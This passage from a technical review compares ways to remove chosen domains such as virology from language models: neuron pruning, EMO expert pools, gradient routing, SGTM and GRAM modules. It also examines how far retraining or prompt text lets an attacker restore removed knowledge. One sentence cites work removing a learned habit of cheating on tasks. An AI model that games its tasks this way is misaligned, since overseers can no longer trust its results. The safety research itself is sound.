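Neither study retrains a model after deleting its most important neurons. He and colleagues fine-tuned after deleting the least important ones, and they leave a full study of recovery to future work. Nobody knows whether the lost maths or coding ability would return within a few steps or only after extensive training. The model with 12 neurons deleted would make a good first case. If brief training on encyclopedia articles without any maths restored its GSM8K score, its arithmetic must have survived the deletion. A model missing the top tenth of its neurons for code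 would need to be compared with a data-filtered model.

In such an experiment, further training would not restore the deleted neurons. Once all three of a neuron's weight vectors are zero, its output and the gradients for all its weights are also zero, so ordinary gradient training cannot change those weights. Other neurons would have to take over, as they did when Lo and colleagues retrained models after removing neurons that represented place names.

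Ordinary pretraining moves domains between neurons. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE, a fully open model, from 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens of training. The domains were about equally separate throughout, with samples from the same set sharing 48 to 50 percentage points more of their top neurons than samples from different sets. But the neurons' importance rankings at the start and end had an average correlation of only 0.34. A domain can therefore stay separate while the neurons it uses change, so it is risky to assume that deleting a model's current code neurons would stop it from relearning code with others.

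## Training experts to group by subject (EMO)

The pruning methods described so far have to rely on whatever specialisation ordinary training produced. In mixture-of-experts models, experts often specialise by type of word more than by subject, so a single medical article can use most of the experts in a layer. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead trained a model, EMO, to process each document with a limited group of experts, so that a developer can later keep the group for one subject and delete the rest.

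### Why experts sort words

A router multiplies a token's hidden state h by a matrix R to get one score per expert, so tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, express this as a bound:

‖R·h_i − R·h_j‖ ≤ ‖R·Π‖ · ‖Π·(h_i − h_j)‖ + a small remainder

Here Π keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most. If two tokens hardly differ in those directions, their expert scores hardly differ either. But tokens with quite different hidden states can still share experts.

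Experts can specialise by subject only if the hidden states differ by subject. In the first layers, the hidden states mostly reflect the token itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. For that word, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in both contexts in the first layer, and increasingly different ones in later layers.

Load balancing can also work against grouping by subject. Developers usually add a penalty to the training loss so that the router doesn't send everything to a few experts. For n experts it is

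L_LB = n · Σ f_i · P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the router's average probability for that expert. Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the training batch contains a single medical article. If the router confidently sends half the tokens to expert 1 and half to expert 2, the penalty is 4 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5) = 2. If it spreads them evenly over all four experts, the penalty is 1, the lowest it can be. Sorting by word type avoids the extra penalty because nearly every article contains nouns, verbs and prepositions.

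Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in a simplified model that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which in a small batch may be their subject. They suggest that this explains an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches use the same experts for every topic. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained for comparison with EMO seems to have used balancing over large batches too, and its experts still specialized by word rather than by subject.

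### The dispute over specialisation

To see how that ordinary model divides tokens among its experts, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents and grouped them all into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. They had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, name the clusters. The names referred to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread across many clusters. For a health article, the most common cluster was "Possessives & Definite Articles".

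DeepSeek-R1 seems to contradict this, because its highest-ranked experts differ by subject and deleting a subject's experts hurts performance on that subject most. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, also found that routing responds to meaning. They gave six models 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in carrying camping gear and in sound carrying over water. The chosen experts overlapped more when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The effect was clearest in DeepSeek-R1's middle layers, but the differences were only a few hundredths on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, and the meaning of a word is much narrower than a subject.

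Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that people can interpret expert specialisation at all. They took 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 contest maths problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing as much as which problem it solves. But all the problems were maths, so the result has little bearing on whether maths and law use different experts. The researchers accept that maths text and general web text activate different experts.

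Their experiments also show that testing on prompts alone can make experts look redundant. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 experts (out of 32) that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when the text also included answers. Dong and colleagues' EASY-EP reduces this risk because its calibration data include the model's own answers.

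Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, take a position between the two camps, concluding that experts specialize in small tasks rather than broad domains. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts based on the texts on which each contributed most. In OLMoE, one expert completed chemical suffixes, one closed brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), and one worked mostly on patents and legal documents.

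Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how unevenly each expert promoted words across the groups. The unevenness was greatest with 5,000 groups, which they take as a sign of narrow specialisation. But dividing words into finer groups tends to raise this measure for any expert, including one devoted to a whole subject. The descriptions of individual experts are more convincing. If the descriptions are right, a model narrowed to law needs the experts for suffixes and conjunctions as well as its patent expert.

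Routing shows only which experts process a token, and the model may not depend on them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, a 2026 study of OLMoE, researchers removed up to seven of the eight experts that a token used in one layer, starting with those that had the highest router weights. The median loss rose by less than 0.02 at every layer tested, but the average rise in the last layer was 0.43 because loss rose sharply for a minority of tokens. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a stricter test on a model that activates 8 of 128 experts. The researchers used routing data to define families of experts for capabilities such as maths and for languages, and they recorded their predictions before deleting any experts. They counted an effect only if it was larger than that of deleting the same number of random experts, and most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

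Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Clustering single tokens mostly groups them by word type, because that is where they differ most. Adding up router weights over a whole set of maths problems averages out the differences between words and shows the effect of the subject. Zhou and colleagues still found this effect when they counted only tokens that occur in every subject, so it is real. Experts in ordinary models therefore seem to specialise by both word type and subject, and the specialisation by word type makes small subsets of experts hard to use alone.

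### One pool of experts per document

Training experts by subject normally requires someone to label the text. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, for example, train separate experts on data chosen for maths, code, tool use and safety. Wang, Bhagia and Min wanted to avoid choosing the domains in advance. They rely on the fact that most documents stick to one subject, so the boundaries between documents can replace labels. In each layer, EMO's training works as follows:

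1. It draws a pool size d at random, between 8 and 127.
2. The router computes its usual probabilities p_t for every token t in the document.
3. The training procedure averages these over the document's T tokens and takes the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool:

   D = Top-d( (1/T) · Σ_t p_t )

4. It sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
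5. Each token uses the eight highest-ranked experts from the pool, as well as the shared expert.

Suppose a layer has five experts, each token uses one, and the pool size is two. The document consists of three words:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| patient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| coughed | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
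| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The pool consists of A and B. An ordinary router would send "the" to D, which may handle that word in every kind of text. In EMO, the word has to go to A or B. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.4 and B has 0.6, so B processes the word. Over many medical documents, B is trained on "the" in medical text, and the pool depends less and less on experts outside it.

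Randomly varying the pool size during training lets developers keep subsets of different sizes later. In shorter training runs with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts, 29.6% with 8 and 33.6% with all of them. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts, 33.7% with 8 and 38.1% with all of them.

Load balancing also had to change, because balancing within a single document pushes tokens towards experts outside that document's pool. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead count expert use across many documents. In the earlier example with four experts, a legal article that uses experts 3 and 4 balances the medical article that uses 1 and 2, and the penalty falls back to 1. Each document can then use only the experts in its pool, while the documents together use every expert. Training was less stable when the researchers balanced expert use over small batches.

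### How small a subset still works

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then 50 billion more at a falling learning rate, and trained the ordinary model on the same data. With all experts present, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on four other sets of tests, including the maths test GSM8K (12.0% against 13.9%). The researchers describe the two models as matched, which is fair for most of these tests, but EMO is noticeably worse at maths.

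For the subset tests, they chose a separate subset of experts for each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, such as law, physics or health, and tested each subset on its own area. They did the same for 13 areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. The table gives average scores before any fine-tuning, with retained shares for MMLU in brackets. The last column is for the ordinary model after 50 billion tokens of additional training with document pools.

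| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% (98%) | 18.2% | 11.0% | 41.3% (94%) |
| 32 | 41.4% (92%) | 17.6% | 11.7% | 38.8% (80%) |
| 16 | 39.9% (84%) | 16.6% | 12.2% | 35.4% (60%) |
| 8 | 36.1% (62%) | 14.7% | 6.9% | 32.1% (41%) |

Wang, Bhagia and Min summarise this as a loss of about 1 point when EMO keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when it keeps an eighth, compared with about 10 and 15 points for the ordinary model. The full EMO model scores only 17.8 points above chance on MMLU, so a 3-point loss is about a sixth of its above-chance score. If the ordinary model's losses apply to MMLU, it kept roughly 43% of its above-chance score with a quarter of its experts and 14% with an eighth.

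Broken output accounts for some of the loss in the smallest subsets of the ordinary model. When asked how much longer one boy had slept than another, the ordinary model with 8 experts repeated the number 2005, while EMO with 8 experts worked out the correct answer. In another example, the ordinary model with 32 experts wrote a coherent solution but left out a step, so not all of its errors at that size came from broken output.

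The last column is relevant to developers who already have an ordinary model. Adding document pools for about 5% of the original training length produced a model that kept 80% of its above-chance score with a quarter of its experts. That is less than EMO's 92%, but probably far more than it would have kept without the pools.

A single prompt with five worked examples was enough to choose the experts for a subject, and the resulting subset performed about as well as one chosen with the full validation set. Random subsets soon fell to the level of guessing as they got smaller, so the choice of experts matters. EMO with 16 experts scored 28.3% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on maths problems, slightly above the full model's 27.8% after the same training.

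### Why EASY-EP keeps half the experts but not always a quarter

Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that ordinary models do not work well with only a small subset of their experts, yet EASY-EP removed half of DeepSeek-R1's experts with almost no loss in the wanted domain. Most of this difference is due to the size of the subset. With only a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 lost about a third of its average score.

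The likely reason is that keeping half the experts leaves room for both the subject's specialists and the experts that handle common words and grammar, while keeping only a quarter means removing some of each. EMO's pools avoid this loss because they have learned to handle common words themselves. This explanation fits Dong and colleagues' finding that the top 128 experts overlap more than the top 16 do. Nobody has tested it directly, for instance by checking which word types a heavily pruned model gets wrong.

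Keeping a quarter of the experts leaves DeepSeek-R1 with 64 per layer, eight times as many as a token uses, while EMO has 32, four times as many. EMO therefore retained most of its ability with fewer experts to choose from for each token, although the tests were easier.

Heavy pruning harms some ordinary models less than it harms DeepSeek-R1. When Dong and colleagues kept a quarter of the experts in DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers without long reasoning, its average score fell only from 54.08 to 49.19. A large model can therefore have usable subsets of experts without special training, at least when its answers are short.

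Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried EASY-EP on their own models. On the ordinary model, it did better than ranking experts by router probability when the subsets were fairly large, but performance still fell sharply with smaller subsets. On EMO, both methods worked well. The researchers infer that training has to create the groups, because no selection method can find groups that training did not create. Their evidence supports this for small models and small subsets. Nobody has trained a model of DeepSeek's size with document pools, so it is unknown whether this also holds at that scale.

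### What a subset can still do in other subjects

In the main results, each subset of experts is tested only on the subject it was chosen for. These tests show that the law subset is sufficient for law, but it might also be able to answer many physics questions, which the tests don't measure. The appendices don't include scores on other subjects either.

Dong and colleagues ran such tests on DeepSeek-R1. The full model scored 92.66% on the medical licensing exam. With half its experts, it scored 75.88% when they were chosen for science, 46.43% when they were chosen for maths, and 41.79% when they were chosen for programming. Equivalent tests for EMO would be easy to run, because the model and its ordinary counterpart are public and MMLU already divides the questions by subject. Researchers could test each of the 16 subsets on the questions for all 16 areas. Testing random subsets of the same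 size would show how much ability the model loses just from being smaller.

Indirect evidence suggests that EMO's subsets are narrower. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web document. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of use, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model, while pairs in EMO scored below 0.4, especially in later layers. EMO's clusters also matched subjects, such as health, US politics and film reviews. But the early layers showed little division by subject in either model, so experts there probably serve many subjects.

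MMLU also has an "other" category for questions that fit nowhere else, which the averages above exclude. In the shorter training runs, EMO subsets chosen for this category did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as concrete evidence that groups of experts have localised abilities. The result suggests that a small subset cannot cover a broad mixture of subjects, but it does not measure how much physics remains in a subset chosen for law.

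The attention layers and the shared expert stay in the model whichever subject is kept, and they process every document during training, so they can learn from all of them. The training objective also doesn't penalise a pool for containing knowledge from outside its subject. The average pool size is 67.5, more than half of the experts, so documents on different subjects must often have used the same experts. Many documents also mix subjects. For example, a news report about a court case over a drug trial trains the same pool on medicine and law.

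### The proposal to switch off expert groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could also disable selected groups of experts, as a possible alternative to filtering the training data, but they have not tested this. For example, an application for children might exclude experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical experts available only to some users.

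Switching off one subject would be harder than keeping only one, which is the use the EMO paper tested. Keeping 16 experts for maths deletes the other 112, including most of those for biology. Switching off biology might delete 16 and leave 112, any of which could have learned some biology from the larger pools. The router would also send biology tokens to the best remaining experts. In DeepSeek-R1, deleting only the subject-specific experts left most of the targeted ability in place.

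Even choosing which experts to switch off is not straightforward. EMO's clusters are groups of tokens with similar routing, not groups of experts, and one expert can contribute to several clusters. A developer would have to decide how much an expert may contribute to health articles before it counts as a biomedical expert, then check what else the model loses without it. Anyone who has the complete model can also switch a disabled expert back on, so a developer who releases the weights would have to delete the expert instead.

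## Training removable modules for chosen domains (GRAM)

EMO groups its experts without labels, so a developer learns only after training which of them serve biology. Other researchers label some of the training text and decide in advance which part of the network will learn from it. Their main tool is gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters. If biology text can change only one small part of a network, deleting that part should remove most of what the network learned from that text.

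In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each weight's ordinary training step by a mask:

change in θ_i = −α · m_i(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θ_i

Here α is the learning rate, and the mask m_i(x) is 1 if the text x may update the weight and 0 if it may not. The mask does not affect the prediction, so the whole network can help predict the next word of a biology article, but only the weights reserved for biology change afterwards.

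### From domain experts to gradient routing

An earlier method kept different kinds of text separate during prediction as well as during training updates. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each kind its own expert in every layer. Each document's label decided which expert processed it, and a developer could later delete an expert without further training.

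This design has two weaknesses. Each expert must learn ordinary language from its own domain's text, which is a problem when that text is scarce. And if some medical papers are unlabeled, another expert learns medicine from them.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) kept the whole network active for every text but restricted which parameters a text could update. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When every forest story was labelled, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining if the stories had been removed by data filtering. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. Whenever labels were missing, deleting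 the forest expert from a DEMix model improved its predictions of forest stories, because the remaining general expert had seen far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, and predicted such stories better than the forest expert did.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradient routing to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features also help predict related text that has no label, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from that text. In one model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the hidden state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

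Their largest experiment used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion at first damaged the whole model. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two of the biology texts to see whether the ability returned. Afterwards the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on hazardous biology but only 0.032 above it on web text, which means perplexity was about 20% and 3% higher, respectively. The increase on biology was nearly as large (0.171) when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.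 However, training on two texts is a very mild test of whether the ability can return, and this experiment had no model trained on filtered data for comparison.

### Selective gradient masking and data filtering

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a less damaging version of the 2024 method. The 2024 method blocked the training signal at the outputs of neurons, which also distorted the updates to weights in earlier layers because the signal travels backwards through the network. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. It also switches off the reserved weights while the model trains on text labelled as general, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

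They tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted domain. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles that a classifier labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the share of training compute that each method effectively wasted, so 5% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less compute.

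| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time saved. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less harm to the neighbouring sciences. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's gain in removing biology looks small relative to the added harm to those sciences. Shilov and colleagues therefore also compared the models throughout training, and SGTM had the higher loss on biology at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. A likely reason is that articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology, which the weak filter lets through and SGTM partly diverts into the reserved weights.

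To measure how quickly the models relearned biology, the researchers fine-tuned each one on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. It took 325 steps for the weak-filter model and 350 steps for both SGTM and the strict filter. Those 350 steps included 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data. SGTM relearned slowly partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers instead started from a weak-filter model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM, it relearned biology at about the same pace as SGTM in the later stages.

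Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the weights that remain after deletion. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then deleted the Spanish module. The remaining weights performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, all very small by current standards.

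### How GRAM trains its modules

SGTM sets aside one part of the network for one unwanted domain. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several domains with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). In every layer, the feed-forward half consists of a large core network and one small module per domain. For a hidden state h the output is

core(h) + Σ m_i · E_i(h)

where E_i is the module for domain i and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router. During training, the label of each batch of text determines which parts take part in the prediction and which parts the training step updates:

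| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every active part |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core sometimes |

The core also includes the attention layers and everything else outside the modules. Two probabilities determine how often "sometimes" is, and both involve a compromise.

The first, core robustness, is the chance that a random module is switched on for general text during training. If it is zero, the core performs worse when somebody switches a module on, and if it is one, the core performs worse without a module. Roland and colleagues used 0.2 in their experiments on realistic data.

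The second setting, auxiliary spread, is the chance that text from a domain updates the core as well as the domain's module. Raising it lets the core learn from more text, which improves the model's performance on general text and on the domains it keeps, but it also leaves more of a domain's knowledge in the core after its module is removed. In the experiments on realistic data, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the core as frozen while the model trains on virology.

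Switching a module off removes its term from the sum in every layer and changes nothing else. A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the module instead, as with EMO's experts. A module can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number rising from 0 to 1, performance on its domain rose smoothly and performance on general text stayed level.

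### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss. A given difference in loss means more for a well-trained model than for a poor one, because each further reduction takes more training. They therefore convert every loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline model's training that would have produced the same loss. The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data.

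For each domain they fit a curve to the baseline's loss over its training steps s,

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

and read off the step at which the baseline had the loss in question. Dividing that step by the one that matches the baseline's final loss gives the ratio. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, ends with a loss of 2.00 on virology papers and had a loss of 2.14 at step 5,000. A model whose loss on those papers is 2.14 then has a compute ratio of 0.5.

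In this example, a model with a ratio of 0.5 has a loss only 7% higher than the baseline's, so the ratio does not mean that the model has half the baseline's knowledge. A data-filtered model still scores above zero because general text helps it to predict a virology paper. A model that ends up better than the baseline has a ratio above one.

### Switching off story topics

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. They also trained five data-filtered models, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one topic each.

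GRAM came close to all five. Its compute ratio, averaged over the configurations, was 0.95 on topics it kept and 0.77 on topics it removed, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. A DEMix model reached only 0.18 on the topics it kept and 0.25 on general stories, because its experts had no shared core.

The results behind these averages differ widely by topic. With all four modules off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on stories set in bygone eras. The model that had never trained on either topic scored 0.64 and 0.90. Stories about the past evidently share so much with other stories that leaving them out of training makes little difference. A method that imitates data filtering can't remove more than filtering does without damaging the model.

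One sample prompt, about a boy who wakes to a whirring sound outside his home, illustrates what a lower ratio means in practice. The model wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and wrote an equally fluent story about tiny robots in the fields when the module was off.

### Four realistic domains

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four further domains contributed about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code.

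Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was data filtering, with a separate model for each configuration. The second trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each domain. The third, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that takes a fully trained model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about text from the unwanted domains. To test for regrowth, they fine-tuned every model on 512 sequences from each removed domain, about 0.5 million tokens, and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The compute ratios Roland and colleagues give for the four methods, averaged over five configurations, are:

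| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt seemed to have removed the most knowledge. But it regained most of what it had lost during fine-tuning, so the knowledge must have remained in its weights. GRAM regained far less, but somewhat more than the data-filtered models did from the same text (0.09 against 0.05). A little knowledge of the removed domains therefore probably survives in GRAM's core, which would fit with the core having learned from half of the domain batches.

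On the domains it kept, GRAM did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this to training on all four domains at once, since each filtered model was trained on at most one. But they also sampled GRAM's domain text at three or four times its share of the data, which could account for some of the difference.

Here too, results for the removed domains vary widely around the average. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike the other programming languages in the general data, so the core learned almost nothing that helped to predict it. A model without its cybersecurity module still predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training. The adapters gave similar ratios (0.10, 0.60 and 0.72), so the differences probably come more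 from how much each domain overlaps with the general text than from any fault in GRAM.

The adapter results leave it unclear whether gradient routing is necessary. Adapters removed slightly more than GRAM, resisted fine-tuning slightly better, and also need only one model. GRAM works better when several domains are wanted together. With all four modules on, its ratio was 0.95 on virology and 0.90 on general text, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for the model with four adapters. One training run with four modules therefore gives 16 usable configurations, which would take 16 runs with filtering. Roland and colleagues add that their experiment suited adapters because each had only a small amount of text to learn from.

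### Larger models

They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion and always keeping virology. The ratios for the removed domains fell steadily:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after fine-tuning | GRAM after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
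| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline model mostly learns general features of language from a virology or physics paper, and that a filtered model can learn these from other text. A larger baseline also learns things found only in the domain's own papers, so a model trained without those papers falls further behind it. However, they note that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms.

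The finding that resistance to fine-tuning grew with model size needs more caution. The fine-tuning text stayed at 512 sequences while the training data grew a hundredfold. Those sequences equaled about a fifth of the text the smallest model would have seen from a domain in normal training, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Measured resistance was therefore likely to rise somewhat even if larger models were no harder to retrain. Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder with scale, but nobody measured how much text or compute an attacker would need at each size.

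The retraining budget was also small. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited adversary, so they warn that even data-filtered models would partly recover with much more retraining. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models, both the filtered and SGTM models recovered completely after 85 to 92 million tokens, more than 150 times this budget. GRAM's results support the claim that it behaves much like a data-filtered model under light retraining, but they don't show how the two compare under heavy retraining.

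GRAM's ratio on virology with the module on jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters, but this jump is an artefact. In the smaller models, the way the researchers summed gradients over several small batches diluted the modules' updates, so they compensated by drawing domain text more often. They fixed the summing for the largest model but forgot to undo the compensation. The results at the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each.

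### When half the labels are missing

In all these experiments, Roland and colleagues assumed that every text had the right label. They also trained 400-million-parameter models after discarding half of the labels. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general, so their models learned the unwanted domains from it. GRAM activated and updated the core and all four modules together on unlabelled batches.

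With all the unwanted domains removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, but its ratio on general text was also slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Absorption is again the likely explanation for the low ratio on the removed domains. The virology module already predicts virology better than the other parts do, so it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology papers.

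Fine-tuning on the 512 sequences reduced GRAM's lead from 0.25 to 0.09. GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while the filtered model stayed at 0.85 because it had already learned what it could from so little text.

The experiment removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might miss every paper that discusses a virus in unusual terms, leaving the module with no labelled examples of such papers to start from. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions for future research.

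### Objections and replies

The hardest problem is that domains overlap. Biology and virology may be so closely related that removing knowledge of one always harms knowledge of the other, and Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues reply that gradient routing could at least offer a better trade-off than filtering, since it can target a narrow ability while the model keeps learning from the surrounding subject. The Wikipedia results partly support this, because SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter did and harmed medicine and chemistry less. The harm to those subjects was still equivalent to losing 38% of the training compute.

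Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that methods like GRAM lose the benefits of learning from all sources together and cannot handle many small sources, because each source needs its own neurons. In their method, each Wikipedia article updates a shared set of neurons plus its own selection of 100 from a common pool of 8,000. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's selection, which a developer can switch off. Their method therefore suits requests to delete a single source. GRAM is meant for a few broad domains, and its core does share some of the learning across them, which weakens removal.

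The trend up to 5 billion parameters is encouraging, but nobody has tried GRAM on a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones. It has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic, which worked with the researchers, says "we're not sure it ever will be". GRAM would also make training more complicated and performance on general text slightly worse.

The models in these experiments were also trained only to predict text. Commercial models go through further stages that teach them to follow instructions, and these might strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that gradient routing can work at that stage, using it to remove a habit of cheating on tasks from models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. But they added their modules after the original training, so this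 does not show that modules from the original training would stay separate through the later stages.

Another limitation is that all the measurements are of loss. Roland and colleagues note that loss is generally a good predictor of task performance. They also examined single sentences and found that switching a module off raised the loss mainly on technical words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and hardly at all on ordinary ones. But a developer can't tell from a compute ratio of 0.65 on nuclear physics papers whether the model can still answer a dangerous question. Multiple-choice exams in the removed domains could begin to test this, although models of this size may score too close to chance for a drop to show.

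Finally, a model might recover missing knowledge from text in its prompt, without retraining. A reader raised this under the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. The reply was that data filtering has the same limit, that a developer who runs the model can monitor what users feed into it, and that supplying a whole subject in the prompt takes an attacker far more effort than asking a model that already knows it. Monitoring does not help once the weights are public.

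### Removing listed domains

Like removal-guided pruning, GRAM removes only the domains that someone has listed. With all four modules off, the 800-million-parameter model can still predict web text, ordinary code and papers on every other science. Turning it into a model for medicine alone would require a label and a module for each subject it should lose. The largest number of modules tested so far is 20, for topics in children's stories. Even with enough modules, the core would remain, and it contains most of the parameters, so deleting modules saves little memory.

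The developer also has to write the list before training starts. A developer who discovers a new hazard afterward would have to retrain the model or try to move the relevant knowledge out of the finished network, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts with removable experts.

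## Moving existing knowledge into removable experts (REX)

Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory developed REX (relocating into removable experts) for finished mixture-of-experts models. It adds experts, tries to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them and then deletes them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* explains that the developer can keep a full model for authorised users and release the reduced one. The reduced model has as many experts as the original, so REX saves no memory.

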